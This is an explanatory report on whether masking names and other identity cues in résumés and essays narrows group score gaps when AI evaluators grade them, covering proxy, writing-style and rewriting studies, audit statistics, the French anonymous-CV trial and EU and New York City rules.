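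Applicants whose essays focused on "seeking answers", with words like "telescope" and "question", tended to come from richer households (a correlation of 0.28 with household income). Those who wrote about time management (−0.23) or tutoring groups (−0.25) tended to come from poorer ones. Together, the topics explained 16% of the variation in household income, compared with 13% for writing style and 12% for scores on the SAT, a standardised admissions test.

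Together, the topics explained 16% of the variation in household income, while the single topic most closely linked to income explained only about 8%. This shows how weak cues combine, but 16% is far from enough to identify an applicant's income. Guesses based on the topics would have errors only about 8% smaller than guesses that always used the average income.

Alvero and colleagues didn't study admissions decisions, so they can't say whether these topics helped or hurt applicants. The topics also explained 49% of the variation in SAT scores. An evaluator that preferred essays about telescopes might therefore be reacting to social class, academic preparation or both.

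The link with income was somewhat weaker when the researchers analysed answers to a single question. The shorter text may be one reason, but which question an applicant chooses may also reveal something about them. A university could remove that cue by giving everyone the same question.

*Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) helps to distinguish choosing a different topic from writing a better essay. The researchers studied persuasive essays by American school students, which people had scored from 1 to 6. Students from richer families scored 0.67 points higher on average. The researchers had a language model reword each essay while keeping its argument, then used statistical models to predict how people would have scored the new versions.

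They attribute 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how the two groups' essays were scored. Content includes the quality of reasoning and evidence, so much of that 69% (0.46 points) belongs to Q, the difference in the quality an evaluator is supposed to measure. These percentages hold only if the rewording left the argument intact, which is hard to guarantee. If they're roughly right, hiding the students' backgrounds would leave most of the gap in place.

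There is little evidence on whether AI graders treat topics linked to different groups unfairly. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores for identical writing when told the student's race, social class or type of school. That test varied the student's stated background, and *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* varied writing style, so neither tested the effect of topic. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) says little is known even about how bias appears in automated writing feedback.

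Testing directly whether an AI grader favors certain topics would be harder than a name-swap test, because changing the topic means changing the essay. Teachers could pick pairs of essays they considered equally good, such as one about working in a family restaurant and one about learning to sail. If the grader consistently scored the sailing essays higher, its scores would depend on something the teachers thought irrelevant.

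### Keeping, generalising or deleting a field

An employer can keep each identifying detail, replace it with a more general description, or delete it. The choice should depend on how relevant the detail is to the applicant's ability to do the job.

| Field | Keep | Generalise | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | The job requires them | "Speaks three languages" | They have no bearing on the job |
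| Clubs and volunteering | The organisation's field is relevant | "Treasurer of a student society with 200 members" | The applicant lists membership but no duties |
| Hobbies | The hobby demonstrates a required skill | "Builds electronic devices" | In most other cases |
| School | The employer must verify the qualification | "Bachelor's degree in nursing" | The job requires no degree |
| Courses | The exact subject matters | "Course in public health" | The course is unrelated to the job |
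| Essay topic | The topic is part of the answer | Rarely possible | Not possible without deleting the essay |

Deleting an identity cue can also remove evidence of merit. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered its position in GPT-4's ranking. Suppose an engineering prize for disabled students deserves 0.4 points, but the evaluator deducts 0.1 points because the prize suggests a disability. Keeping the prize adds 0.3 points and deleting it adds nothing, so deletion harms the applicant more than the bias does. If the deduction is 0.6 points, keeping the prize lowers the score by 0.2 points, so deletion is better. Changing the entry to "a national engineering prize" could preserve the full 0.4 points in both cases.

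Generalising can also remove relevant evidence. In another test by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, candidates who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than those who had published in a little-known journal. Replacing both titles with "a scientific journal" would hide the difference in prestige, but also evidence that one paper had passed a more selective review.

A masker has to apply the same rules to every applicant. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's group from full profiles, the models were right for at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the White ones. They mostly answered that they couldn't tell for the White versions, which mentioned things like an alumni network and local mentoring. A masker that deletes only obvious identity cues would probably keep the White applicant's mentoring but delete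 comparable work for an Arab or Black organisation, and the gap left by the deletion could itself become a cue.

Masking may also need to remove more when a language model has helped write the résumé. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen wrote German résumés for people with identical qualifications but different names. It identifies grammatical gender as one way the applicant's identity can enter the text. The German word for engineer is *Ingenieur* for a man and *Ingenieurin* for a woman, so the job title can reveal the applicant's gender even after the name is removed.

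How much these choices reduce a racial gap depends on the model. Yu and colleagues estimated how race affected scores for software developers. In Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, the total effect was 0.77 points, of which 0.75 came through proxies. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the total was similar, but proxies accounted for 0.30 points and job qualifications for 0.59. Removing proxies should therefore reduce the gap much more in Gemini. But Yu and colleagues count the name as a proxy, so masking names alone might remove some of this effect.

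Employers can avoid many of these decisions by changing the application form. If they ask every applicant to describe one occasion when they led a group, and ask about languages only when the job requires them, they have less to delete later.

### Whether models rely more on proxies once the name is gone

If an evaluator gives a single bonus for any sign of a group, as in the earlier example, a college or club would trigger that bonus in place of a deleted name. If it instead reacts to each cue separately and adds up the reactions, the college's effect should stay the same after masking.

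To find out whether masking names changes how much a model relies on the college, a tester needs four versions of each résumé: two colleges, each with and without a name. Suppose changing the college alters the acceptance rate by three percentage points when the name is present and by eight when it is absent. The five-point difference would show that the model relies more on the college after masking.

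None of the experiments described here tested the same content cues with and without names. Tan and colleagues never included names, while Keita and colleagues' header experiment always did. The closest evidence comes from Karvonen and Marks, who tested names and colleges separately. In Mistral Small 24B, with Meta's company description in the prompt, the racial gap from colleges alone was roughly two thirds the size of the gap from names and pronouns. Colleges alone were clearly enough to affect decisions, but they might have had the same effect if names had also been present.

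Employers can run the four-version test on their own evaluator. If the effect of a proxy grows when the name is removed, part of the name effect remains after masking, and the employer would need to generalise or delete the proxy as well.

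## Identity cues in writing style

People write differently depending on their first language, region, class and gender, so an application can still contain clues to the writer's identity after an employer deletes every name, club and school. A masker can't replace these differences with placeholders because they are spread throughout the text.

### How style reveals identity

Grammar often reveals a writer's first language. Russian and Mandarin have no words for "a" and "the", so someone who grew up speaking either may write "I managed team of six people". Vocabulary can point to a region. "Prepone", meaning to bring a meeting forward, suggests India, while "outwith", meaning outside, suggests Scotland. Grammar can also indicate a dialect. In African American English, "she be working late" means she usually works late, while "she working late" means she is doing so now.

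Class shows more in how formal the writing is. Schools and professional families teach people to write "I was responsible for" instead of "I looked after", though plenty of well-off applicants write casually. Alvero and colleagues found that style explained 13% of the variation in household income, which suggests a real but weak link.

Gender shows mostly in tone, which may not be the applicant's own. Keita and colleagues cite research finding that letters of recommendation tend to describe women as communal (warm, helpful) and men as agentic (confident, decisive). In their own experiment, replacing female-coded descriptions with male-coded ones raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter persona. Switching to a man's name, honorific and pronouns raised it in only four. Wording was therefore the more consistent cue, although the researchers had deliberately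 made it stereotypical.

### What GPT-4o could guess from student essays

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, ran a leakage test on 5,592 argumentative essays by American school students. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed each writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay. It could answer "uncertain" to either question. The researchers ran each task with five prompt wordings and took the majority guess and the average score.

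GPT-4o guessed a gender for only about 8% of the writers, with an average accuracy of 92%, so it correctly identified the gender of roughly 7% of all the writers. Some of those correct guesses may have come from content rather than style, as when a student mentions being a girl on the wrestling team.

It guessed first language much more often, for almost 99% of essays, with a reported average accuracy of 82%. About 90% of the writers were native speakers, so a program that always answered "native" would be right about 90% of the time.

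| Essay topic | Essays | Native speakers | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 875 | 97% | 87% |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 839 | 93% | 79% |
| Cell phones at school | 813 | 96% | 79% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 807 | 95% | 75% |
| Community service | 760 | 96% | 84% |
| Distance learning | 1,498 | 75% | 86% |

Distance learning is the only topic on which GPT-4o's reported accuracy beats that trivial strategy.

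However, the "accuracy" in the paper is probably the average of two success rates, one for native speakers and one for non-native speakers, rather than the share of essays guessed correctly. For the essays about grades for extracurricular activities, Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.753 and an F1 of 0.910, with the F1 averaged over native and non-native speakers in proportion to their numbers. If 75.3% of the guesses had been right, this F1 could not have been higher than about 0.85, but an average of the two success rates is consistent with both figures. Always answering "native" would score only 50% by that measure, and GPT-4o did much better.

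This assumption implies that GPT-4o recognised roughly four fifths of the non-native speakers and mistook about one in eight native speakers for non-native. About 87% of its guesses would then be correct, slightly below the 90% from always answering "native". Most of the roughly 1,100 writers it labelled non-native would actually be native speakers, because there were so many native speakers in the sample. GPT-4o can evidently detect something about first language, but its guess about an individual student is unreliable when few of the writers are non-native.

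### Why recognition may not cause the scoring errors

Yang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human raters, on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-4o's average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers when it had guessed a writer's first language correctly, but 0.04 points smaller when its guess was wrong or uncertain.

Visible mistakes in English could cause GPT-4o both to recognise non-native speakers and to misscore their essays, without the recognition affecting the score. Suppose human raters deduct 0.05 points for each grammatical mistake and the model deducts 0.1, whoever wrote the essay. The model's score is then 0.1 points too low for an essay with two mistakes and 0.5 points too low for one with ten. If the model also guesses "non-native" whenever it sees more than five mistakes, the non-native speakers it recognises will be the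 ones with the largest scoring errors, even though their first language had no effect on their scores.

The same explanation predicts the reversal among the wrong guesses. Native speakers whom the model misclassifies as non-native make many mistakes, and non-native speakers whom it misclassifies as native make few, so the native speakers in this group should have the larger errors.

The overall figures also partly compare one essay topic with the other five, because two thirds of the non-native speakers wrote about distance learning. Topic can't explain the whole difference, since among correctly guessed writers on distance learning, the error was still 0.17 points larger for non-native speakers. But on mandatory extracurricular activities and community service, the error was larger for native speakers. The average error also treats scores that are too high and too low alike, so a larger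 error doesn't show that non-native speakers lost marks.

A version of the name-swap test would settle the question better. The tester would submit the same essay twice, once with a note that the student is a native speaker and once with a note that the student isn't. If the score changed, the stated first language would be the cause; otherwise, any penalty would come from the writing itself.

### The same answer in different styles

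*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* changed the style of answers but not their content. The researchers wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways: with grammatical errors, in informal English, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In the informal version of an algebra answer, for example, the student divides by 2 "and boom x = 4".

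Two open-weight models graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge the content and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English. They still penalised all of these in the essays. The table shows how many points essays lost on average compared with the original.

| Style of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
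| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

These losses are large compared with Hoffstedde and colleagues' name effect, which was about 0.16 points on the same ten-point scale, though with different models and texts. The penalties were also consistent. The effect size reported for Llama on informal essays implies that the standard deviation of the loss was only about 0.45 points, so almost every informal essay must have lost at least a point.

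In mathematics and programming, style made little difference. The only statistically significant penalty was 0.40 points, which Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

The researchers explain the contrast by saying that a model can check whether x equals 4 but has to judge an essay from a more general impression, which style can influence. Another possible explanation is that rewriting an argument in slang made it vaguer or weaker, which wouldn't happen to an answer like "x = 4". The researchers wrote the new versions themselves, and their human scores apply to each question rather than to each version. If people had also given the informal essays lower marks for content, part of the 1.90-point deduction would be justified.

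The experiment also doesn't show whether the instruction to ignore style reduced the penalty, because every prompt included it. But the penalty appeared despite the instruction, so a school may not solve the problem just by telling the grader to ignore style. Breaking an essay question into specific points that the grader can check, such as whether the student gives two causes and evidence for each, might make marking essays more like marking mathematics, but the researchers didn't test this.

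### Dialects and national varieties of English

Informal English is different from dialect. Someone who writes "gonna" in a text message can usually write "going to" in an essay, but a dialect speaker may need real effort to write the standard form.

In the best-known test of dialect bias, from 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English that didn't mention race. According to Keita and colleagues, the models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and fairness instructions hid the bias only at a surface level. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the experiment is better evidence that dialect bias can exist than of how strong it is in the models employers use now.

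In *Invisible Filters*, a 2025 study by Rao and colleagues, language models rated transcripts of job interviews, 100 from the UK and 100 from India. The Indian transcripts received lower ratings even after anonymisation, and the researchers linked the difference to features such as sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. When they changed the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region, the ratings didn't change significantly.

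In the sum G = N + P + Q, N is close to zero here even though G isn't, so masking the names in those transcripts would have achieved almost nothing. The study can't separate P from Q, because the British and Indian candidates were different people giving different answers. The gap may partly reflect better answers and partly a preference for British English over equally clear Indian English.

### How a writing tool can put the cue back

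A language model may have written an applicant's résumé, so the style may not be the applicant's own. If the model's input indicated the applicant's gender, the wording can depend on that gender.

*Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan, appeared in PNAS on 16 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six recent language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The prompts assigned the applicant's gender at random. Elass (2024) had registered the team's plan in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, with a third condition in which the model is not given the applicant's gender.

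The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess which gender the model had been writing for. It was right 81% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time if men and women were equally common, as random assignment suggests, so this result doesn't have the base-rate problem of the student essays. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion.

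A gender cue in the wording of a résumé could survive name-masking. Suppose a man and a woman have both run weekly meetings for a team of six, and each pastes an old résumé with a name at the top into a chatbot and asks it to improve that line. The chatbot writes that he "directed weekly meetings for a team of six" and that she "fostered a supportive atmosphere in weekly meetings for a team of six". Even if the employer's software later masks both names perfectly, it leaves "directed" and "fostered" in place because neither word identifies anyone.

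The 81% probably overstates how much gender information remains in real résumés. The models largely made up the applicants' details, which left room for stereotypes. When the researchers supplied detailed education and work experience, the differences between men's and women's résumés shrank. The program was also trained specifically for this task, and an ordinary automated evaluator might not detect the same patterns or respond to them.

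In the experiment, though, the wording did affect evaluation. According to SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), women were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women. They had an advantage in occupations where women are the large majority, and the average difference across all occupations was close to zero. The 4.8 points shouldn't all be attributed to wording, because the models also scored an identical résumé differently when its stated gender changed. Masking could remove the effect of stated gender but leave the effect of wording.

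Asking the models for gender-neutral treatment changed very little. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, compared with an original penalty of about 2.7%.

A writing tool can also change the facts a text presents about a person. Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote résumés from the same information but presented women as younger and less experienced than men. An evaluator that preferred the man's résumé would be responding to an apparent difference in qualifications. Masking could not correct this difference without information about the applicant's real history.

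Applicants can partly protect themselves by leaving their name and gender out of the prompt, giving the tool specific facts and checking what it does with them. This may not be enough if their writing style reveals their gender. Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that chatbots replied less formally, and in simpler language, to wording associated with women.

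### Rewriting every text in one neutral style

If style reveals identity, a language model could rewrite every application in the same plain style before the evaluator reads it. This would hide misspellings, missing articles, slang, dialect and most gendered adjectives, but not what the applicant chose to write about or the order of the points.

How much rewriting would narrow a group gap depends on how much of the gap comes from style. In Kunievsky and Pertusi's school essays, style accounted for 26% of the 0.67-point gap between richer and poorer students. If a grader behaved like the study's human raters, perfect rewriting would remove about 0.17 points and leave about 0.5.

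The main danger is that the rewriter changes the meaning. Take this invented line from an application:

> Me and two others pretty much sorted the records mess, took us six months.

A rewriter might turn it into:

> I led a team of three that resolved a records backlog within six months.

The new sentence sounds neutral but adds a claim of leadership that the applicant never made. It also omits "pretty much", so a job that was nearly done now appears finished. A more faithful version would be "Two colleagues and I largely reorganised the records in six months". Someone who reads only the rewritten text can't tell whether it is accurate.

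In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026), three open-weight models rewrote real résumés that predate ChatGPT to suit particular job advertisements. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences contained content that the originals did not support. The résumés also became more alike. When they were ranked by similarity to the advertisement, a single round of rewriting replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. Drawing five candidates at random from the pool would replace three quarters of them on average.

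Those models were asked to make each applicant look like a better match, which encourages exaggeration. A model told to simplify the style and add nothing should invent much less. But when Pappalardo replaced or removed the unsupported content, more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. Changes in wording can apparently reorder candidates even when the facts are right, at least for evaluators that rank by similarity.

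Some of that reordering might be desirable. If the original ranking rewarded applicants for happening to use the same words as the advertisement, a new ranking could be fairer. Similarity scores alone can't show which ranking is better, so someone has to judge the candidates independently.

An employer who tries neutral rewriting should mask names before the text is rewritten. Otherwise the rewriter's word choice may vary with the applicant's gender, as it did for the models in the Bocconi experiment, and add the kind of cue that rewriting was meant to remove. The same model should rewrite every application, including the polished ones, because leaving some in their original form would show which applicants had needed help.

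The answers from *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* would make a good test of rewriting. Each question has four versions of the same answer, so a tester could rewrite all 240 and have a model grade them again. If rewriting works, the four versions should receive nearly the same score. The tester would also need to check that strong answers still score higher than weak ones, because a rewriter that made every answer equally bland would also give the four versions similar scores.

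Neutral rewriting doesn't work when the evaluator is supposed to assess style, as in an English test that scores essays out of 5 for content and out of 5 for language.

| | Content | Language | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Essay B | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The rewriter gives both essays excellent English, so A overtakes B. In an English test the new order is wrong, because half of A's mark now measures the rewriter's ability. If the essays were chemistry reports, the new order would be right, since A has the better content. Similarly, a newspaper hiring an editor needs to see how applicants write, while a warehouse hiring a forklift driver mostly doesn't.

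Many assignments fall in between, such as a history essay in which clear writing deserves some credit. For these, a school could have the evaluator score the content from the rewritten version and the language from the original, in separate sessions, and combine the two scores using fixed weights. A student with weak English would still lose marks for language, but no more than the share the school had assigned to it.

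## Testing whether masking narrows gaps between real groups

A name-swap test can't show what masking does to the gap between real groups, whose texts also differ in content, style and quality. For that, an organisation needs real texts and a record of each author's group. A full test has four parts:

1. Score every text with and without masking, and compare how much each group's scores change.
2. Run a leakage test on the masked texts.
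3. Compare both sets of scores with later outcomes, or with ratings by people who read the texts carefully.
4. Repeat the comparison for each job or essay question.

### Scoring every text twice

Suppose a university has 1,000 essays from each of two groups, and an automated evaluator gives these average scores:

| | Unmasked | Masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6.40 | 6.42 | +0.02 |
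| Group B | 6.00 | 6.07 | +0.07 |
| Gap | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

Both groups score slightly higher without names, but group B gains more. The gap falls by 0.05, which could be due to chance.

If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each gap has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 0.07:

**1.5 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.067**

A fall of 0.05 looks negligible next to that. But most of the 1.5-point spread comes from differences between authors, which affect both scores equally. A brilliant essay scores well with or without a name at the top. Subtracting each essay's unmasked score from its masked score cancels these differences. If the resulting changes have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the difference between the two groups' average changes has a much smaller standard error:

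**0.5 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.022**

The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0.006 to 0.094. Masking probably did narrow the gap, though perhaps by very little.

If a university masked this year's essays and compared the gap with last year's, it would have two separate samples. The difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 0.095, and the university would need 18,000 essays per group in each year to match the paired test's precision. It would also have to assume that this year's students resemble last year's.

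Even the paired test would miss a true fall of 0.05 about four times in ten with 1,000 essays per group, and about two times in ten with 1,600.

Scoring each version several times also helps. Much of a 0.5-point spread could be random variation, like the differences Hoffstedde and colleagues found between scores for identical applications. Averaging four runs halves the random part of the spread.

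The change in score includes the effect of any damage masking does to the text. If the masker deletes more words from group B's essays, their scores may fall because the sentences make less sense. The tester should therefore compare the number of placeholders and refusals in each group. An employer with a fixed pass mark should also count how many people in each group gain or lose a place.

### What successful guessing means

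*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* tests for leakage by removing identifiers from German résumés, making the language gender-neutral, and then training programs to predict gender and ethnicity from what remains. The programs use how often each word occurs, with less weight on words that appear in most résumés. A tester should train such a program on some of the texts and measure its accuracy on the others, because it could memorise the texts it was trained on. The tester should also compare that accuracy with a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

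Repeating the test after deleting one more field shows whether the deletion helped. That field could be the list of languages, for example, which an employer can easily cut. *Beyond the Name* (2026) asks whether ethnicity can still be inferred from a résumé's prose once the languages are accounted for, and treats this as separate from whether bias audits measure real discrimination.

The two questions are separate because a cue can be easy to detect without affecting the score. Imagine two evaluators marking the same masked history essays, in which missing articles such as "the" often reveal the writer's first language. One evaluator checks only whether five facts are present, while the other also deducts 0.3 points for missing articles. A guesser might identify the writer's first language from these essays 85% of the time, but that accuracy wouldn't show that only the second evaluator penalises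 the cue.

The languages on the résumés in Tan and colleagues' study made ethnicity easy to guess, but they affected some models' decisions far more than others'. To measure a cue's effect, a tester has to change the cue and keep the rest of the text the same.

An organisation also shouldn't expect guesses about a writer's group to fall to chance. If the groups' average masked scores still differ by 0.35 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw only the scores could guess the group correctly about 55% of the time. This would be true even if the whole gap came from the quality of the essays. If the groups differ in any quality the evaluator should reward, a text that preserves that quality also preserves some information about the group.

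### Checking accuracy

Masking might narrow a gap by deleting information that the evaluator needs. A masker that deleted every word, for example, would reduce the gap to zero. The tester therefore has to check, separately for each group, whether masked scores are at least as good as unmasked scores at predicting an outcome that matters.

Later outcomes, such as course grades or job performance, are useful but incomplete, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Human ratings can cover everyone. At least two people should rate each text, using the masked version and without seeing the evaluator's score. Otherwise, names may affect their ratings too.

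Such ratings can also help explain the remaining gap. In the sum G = N + P + Q, masking has removed N, so the remaining 0.35 points are P + Q. If human raters using the same scale find a gap of 0.25 points, that estimates Q, and the other 0.10 estimates P, the effect of irrelevant proxies. Both estimates depend on the accuracy of the raters, who may also penalise a dialect or an unfamiliar topic.

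A high accuracy figure can have a trivial cause, such as the length of the texts. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that suggests the order in which hiring committees should read CVs on a Dutch platform for academic jobs. The tool removes names, contact details and birth dates before scoring, but keeps the names of institutions. The team used 300 synthetic CVs, partly because realistic collections are private. The language model that generated them had written longer CVs for stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates at the top.

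Masking would seem not to reduce accuracy on a collection like that, because removing a name barely changes a CV's length. When Mohammadi and colleagues generated new CVs with a shared limit of 700 to 800 words, a different shortcut ranked the candidates almost perfectly, which was to count how often a CV mentioned the journals and conferences named in the job advertisement. It's worth checking how well a simple count would do before trusting an accuracy test.

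### How masking can widen a gap

Masking widens a gap if the names favoured the lower-scoring group, as in the earlier example where N was negative. It can also remove context that explained a weak record.

An evaluator might deduct 0.5 points for a two-year break in someone's work history, but only 0.2 when the name and nationality suggest a recent immigrant, who may have been waiting for a work permit. In a hypothetical applicant pool, everyone in group B appears to be a recent immigrant and nobody in group A does. Such breaks appear in 30% of group B's applications and 10% of group A's.

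| | Average loss for group A | Average loss for group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Masked | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Masking adds 0.09 points to the gap. The paired test on real applications would detect this, but a name-swap test on invented résumés with no breaks would not, because the name makes no difference to those applicants.

### The French trial of anonymous résumés

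The best-known case of masking widening a gap involved human recruiters in France. A 2006 law required firms with more than fifty employees to recruit from anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the rules needed to enforce it. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, began offering anonymous résumés as an option. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the programme with a randomised trial.

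Pôle Emploi invited firms to join a trial if they had asked it to pre-select applicants for jobs lasting more than three months. *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that 1,005 firms accepted, 62% of those invited. For each job, an agent chose suitable applicants, and the firm was then randomly assigned to receive their résumés either in full or without the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers collected results for 1,268 applicants and classed as minority candidates those who were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

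Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to get an interview with ordinary résumés, and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in ten to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so interviews had shifted from minority candidates to other candidates.

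Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. One is that firms chose whether to take part, and those that did were already unusually open to minority candidates. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that, with ordinary résumés, participating firms were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that declined to take part. Masking prevented the participating firms from favouring these candidates.

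The other explanation is that masking hid context that helped minority applicants. These applicants had more breaks in employment, and participating firms were more forgiving of breaks when they could see that an applicant belonged to a minority. The researchers also suggested that seeing a foreign name leads recruiters to make allowances for faults in French.

Self-selection doesn't weaken the result for the firms that took part, because chance decided which of their jobs got anonymous résumés. The result may not apply to the firms that declined, where masking could have reduced discrimination. But a compulsory scheme would have covered both groups, so if they had similar numbers of applicants, masking would have had to narrow the gap by about 17 points at the firms that declined just to cancel the widening at the firms that volunteered. The trial never tested a compulsory version, and the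 government abandoned the policy in 2015.

Masking could have the same effect with an automated evaluator. An employer who masks names before using one of the chat models that favour Black names might remove an advantage for Black applicants, as the French volunteers did for the applicants they had favoured. It is not known whether language models also make allowances for a break in employment.

### Keeping group labels for the audit

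The French researchers could detect the harm only because they knew which applicants belonged to a minority. An organisation that hides ethnicity from the evaluator and keeps no record of it can't tell whether masking narrowed or widened the gap.

Names are a poor substitute for the missing group labels. If two groups are equally large and guessing from names mislabels 15% of each, a true gap of 0.40 looks like 0.28, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. The errors also aren't random. A Black applicant whose name suggests a White person would probably be labelled White, and would also escape any penalty for Black names.

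European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not gender. The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, including employers, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

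The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* allows the use of sensitive data only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The organisation has to secure the data, restrict access, keep other parties from seeing them and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An employer can measure a name effect with invented résumés, so measuring that effect alone would probably not justify using sensitive data. Measuring the gap between real groups is a better justification, because it cannot be done with invented applicants.

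Article 4a allows employers to test for bias but doesn't require it. Providers of hiring tools will have to examine their systems for bias, but the amended Act delays this duty until 2 December 2027.

New York City's Local Law 144, which Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe as in effect since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers who use these tools must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects members of different groups, so it can show a gap that remains after masking. Measuring how masking changed the gap would require scoring the unmasked texts as well.

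Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring tools, has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own agency had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

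### How a pooled audit hides gaps in single jobs

An audit can follow the rules and still miss a large gap if it combines different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
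|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Finance | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.0 |

The combined figure suggests perfect equality, which is no help to a Black applicant for the finance job.

This happened with a real tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by the company pymetrics. The study shows how much pooling can hide, but it has no bearing on whether masking works, because the company's software scores how applicants play online games and doesn't read their applications.

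US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.62% of those with enough data failed the test for Black applicants and 5.32% failed it for Asian applicants. More than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed the test for them.

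New York's official guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions and even different employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately.

That requires a lot of data. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, and only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough labelled data to test for a gap affecting Black applicants. The paired test also needs a lot of data. With 50 applications per group for one job, and the same 0.5-point spread as before, the change in the gap has a standard error of 0.10, so a fall of 0.05 would be too small to detect. An employer can group similar jobs together, but should first check that masking doesn't narrow the gap in some and widen it in others.

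### Field studies with real applicants or students

As of December 2026, no published field study appears to compare masked with unmasked AI scores for real applicants or students and report how the gap between groups changes, though several studies come close.

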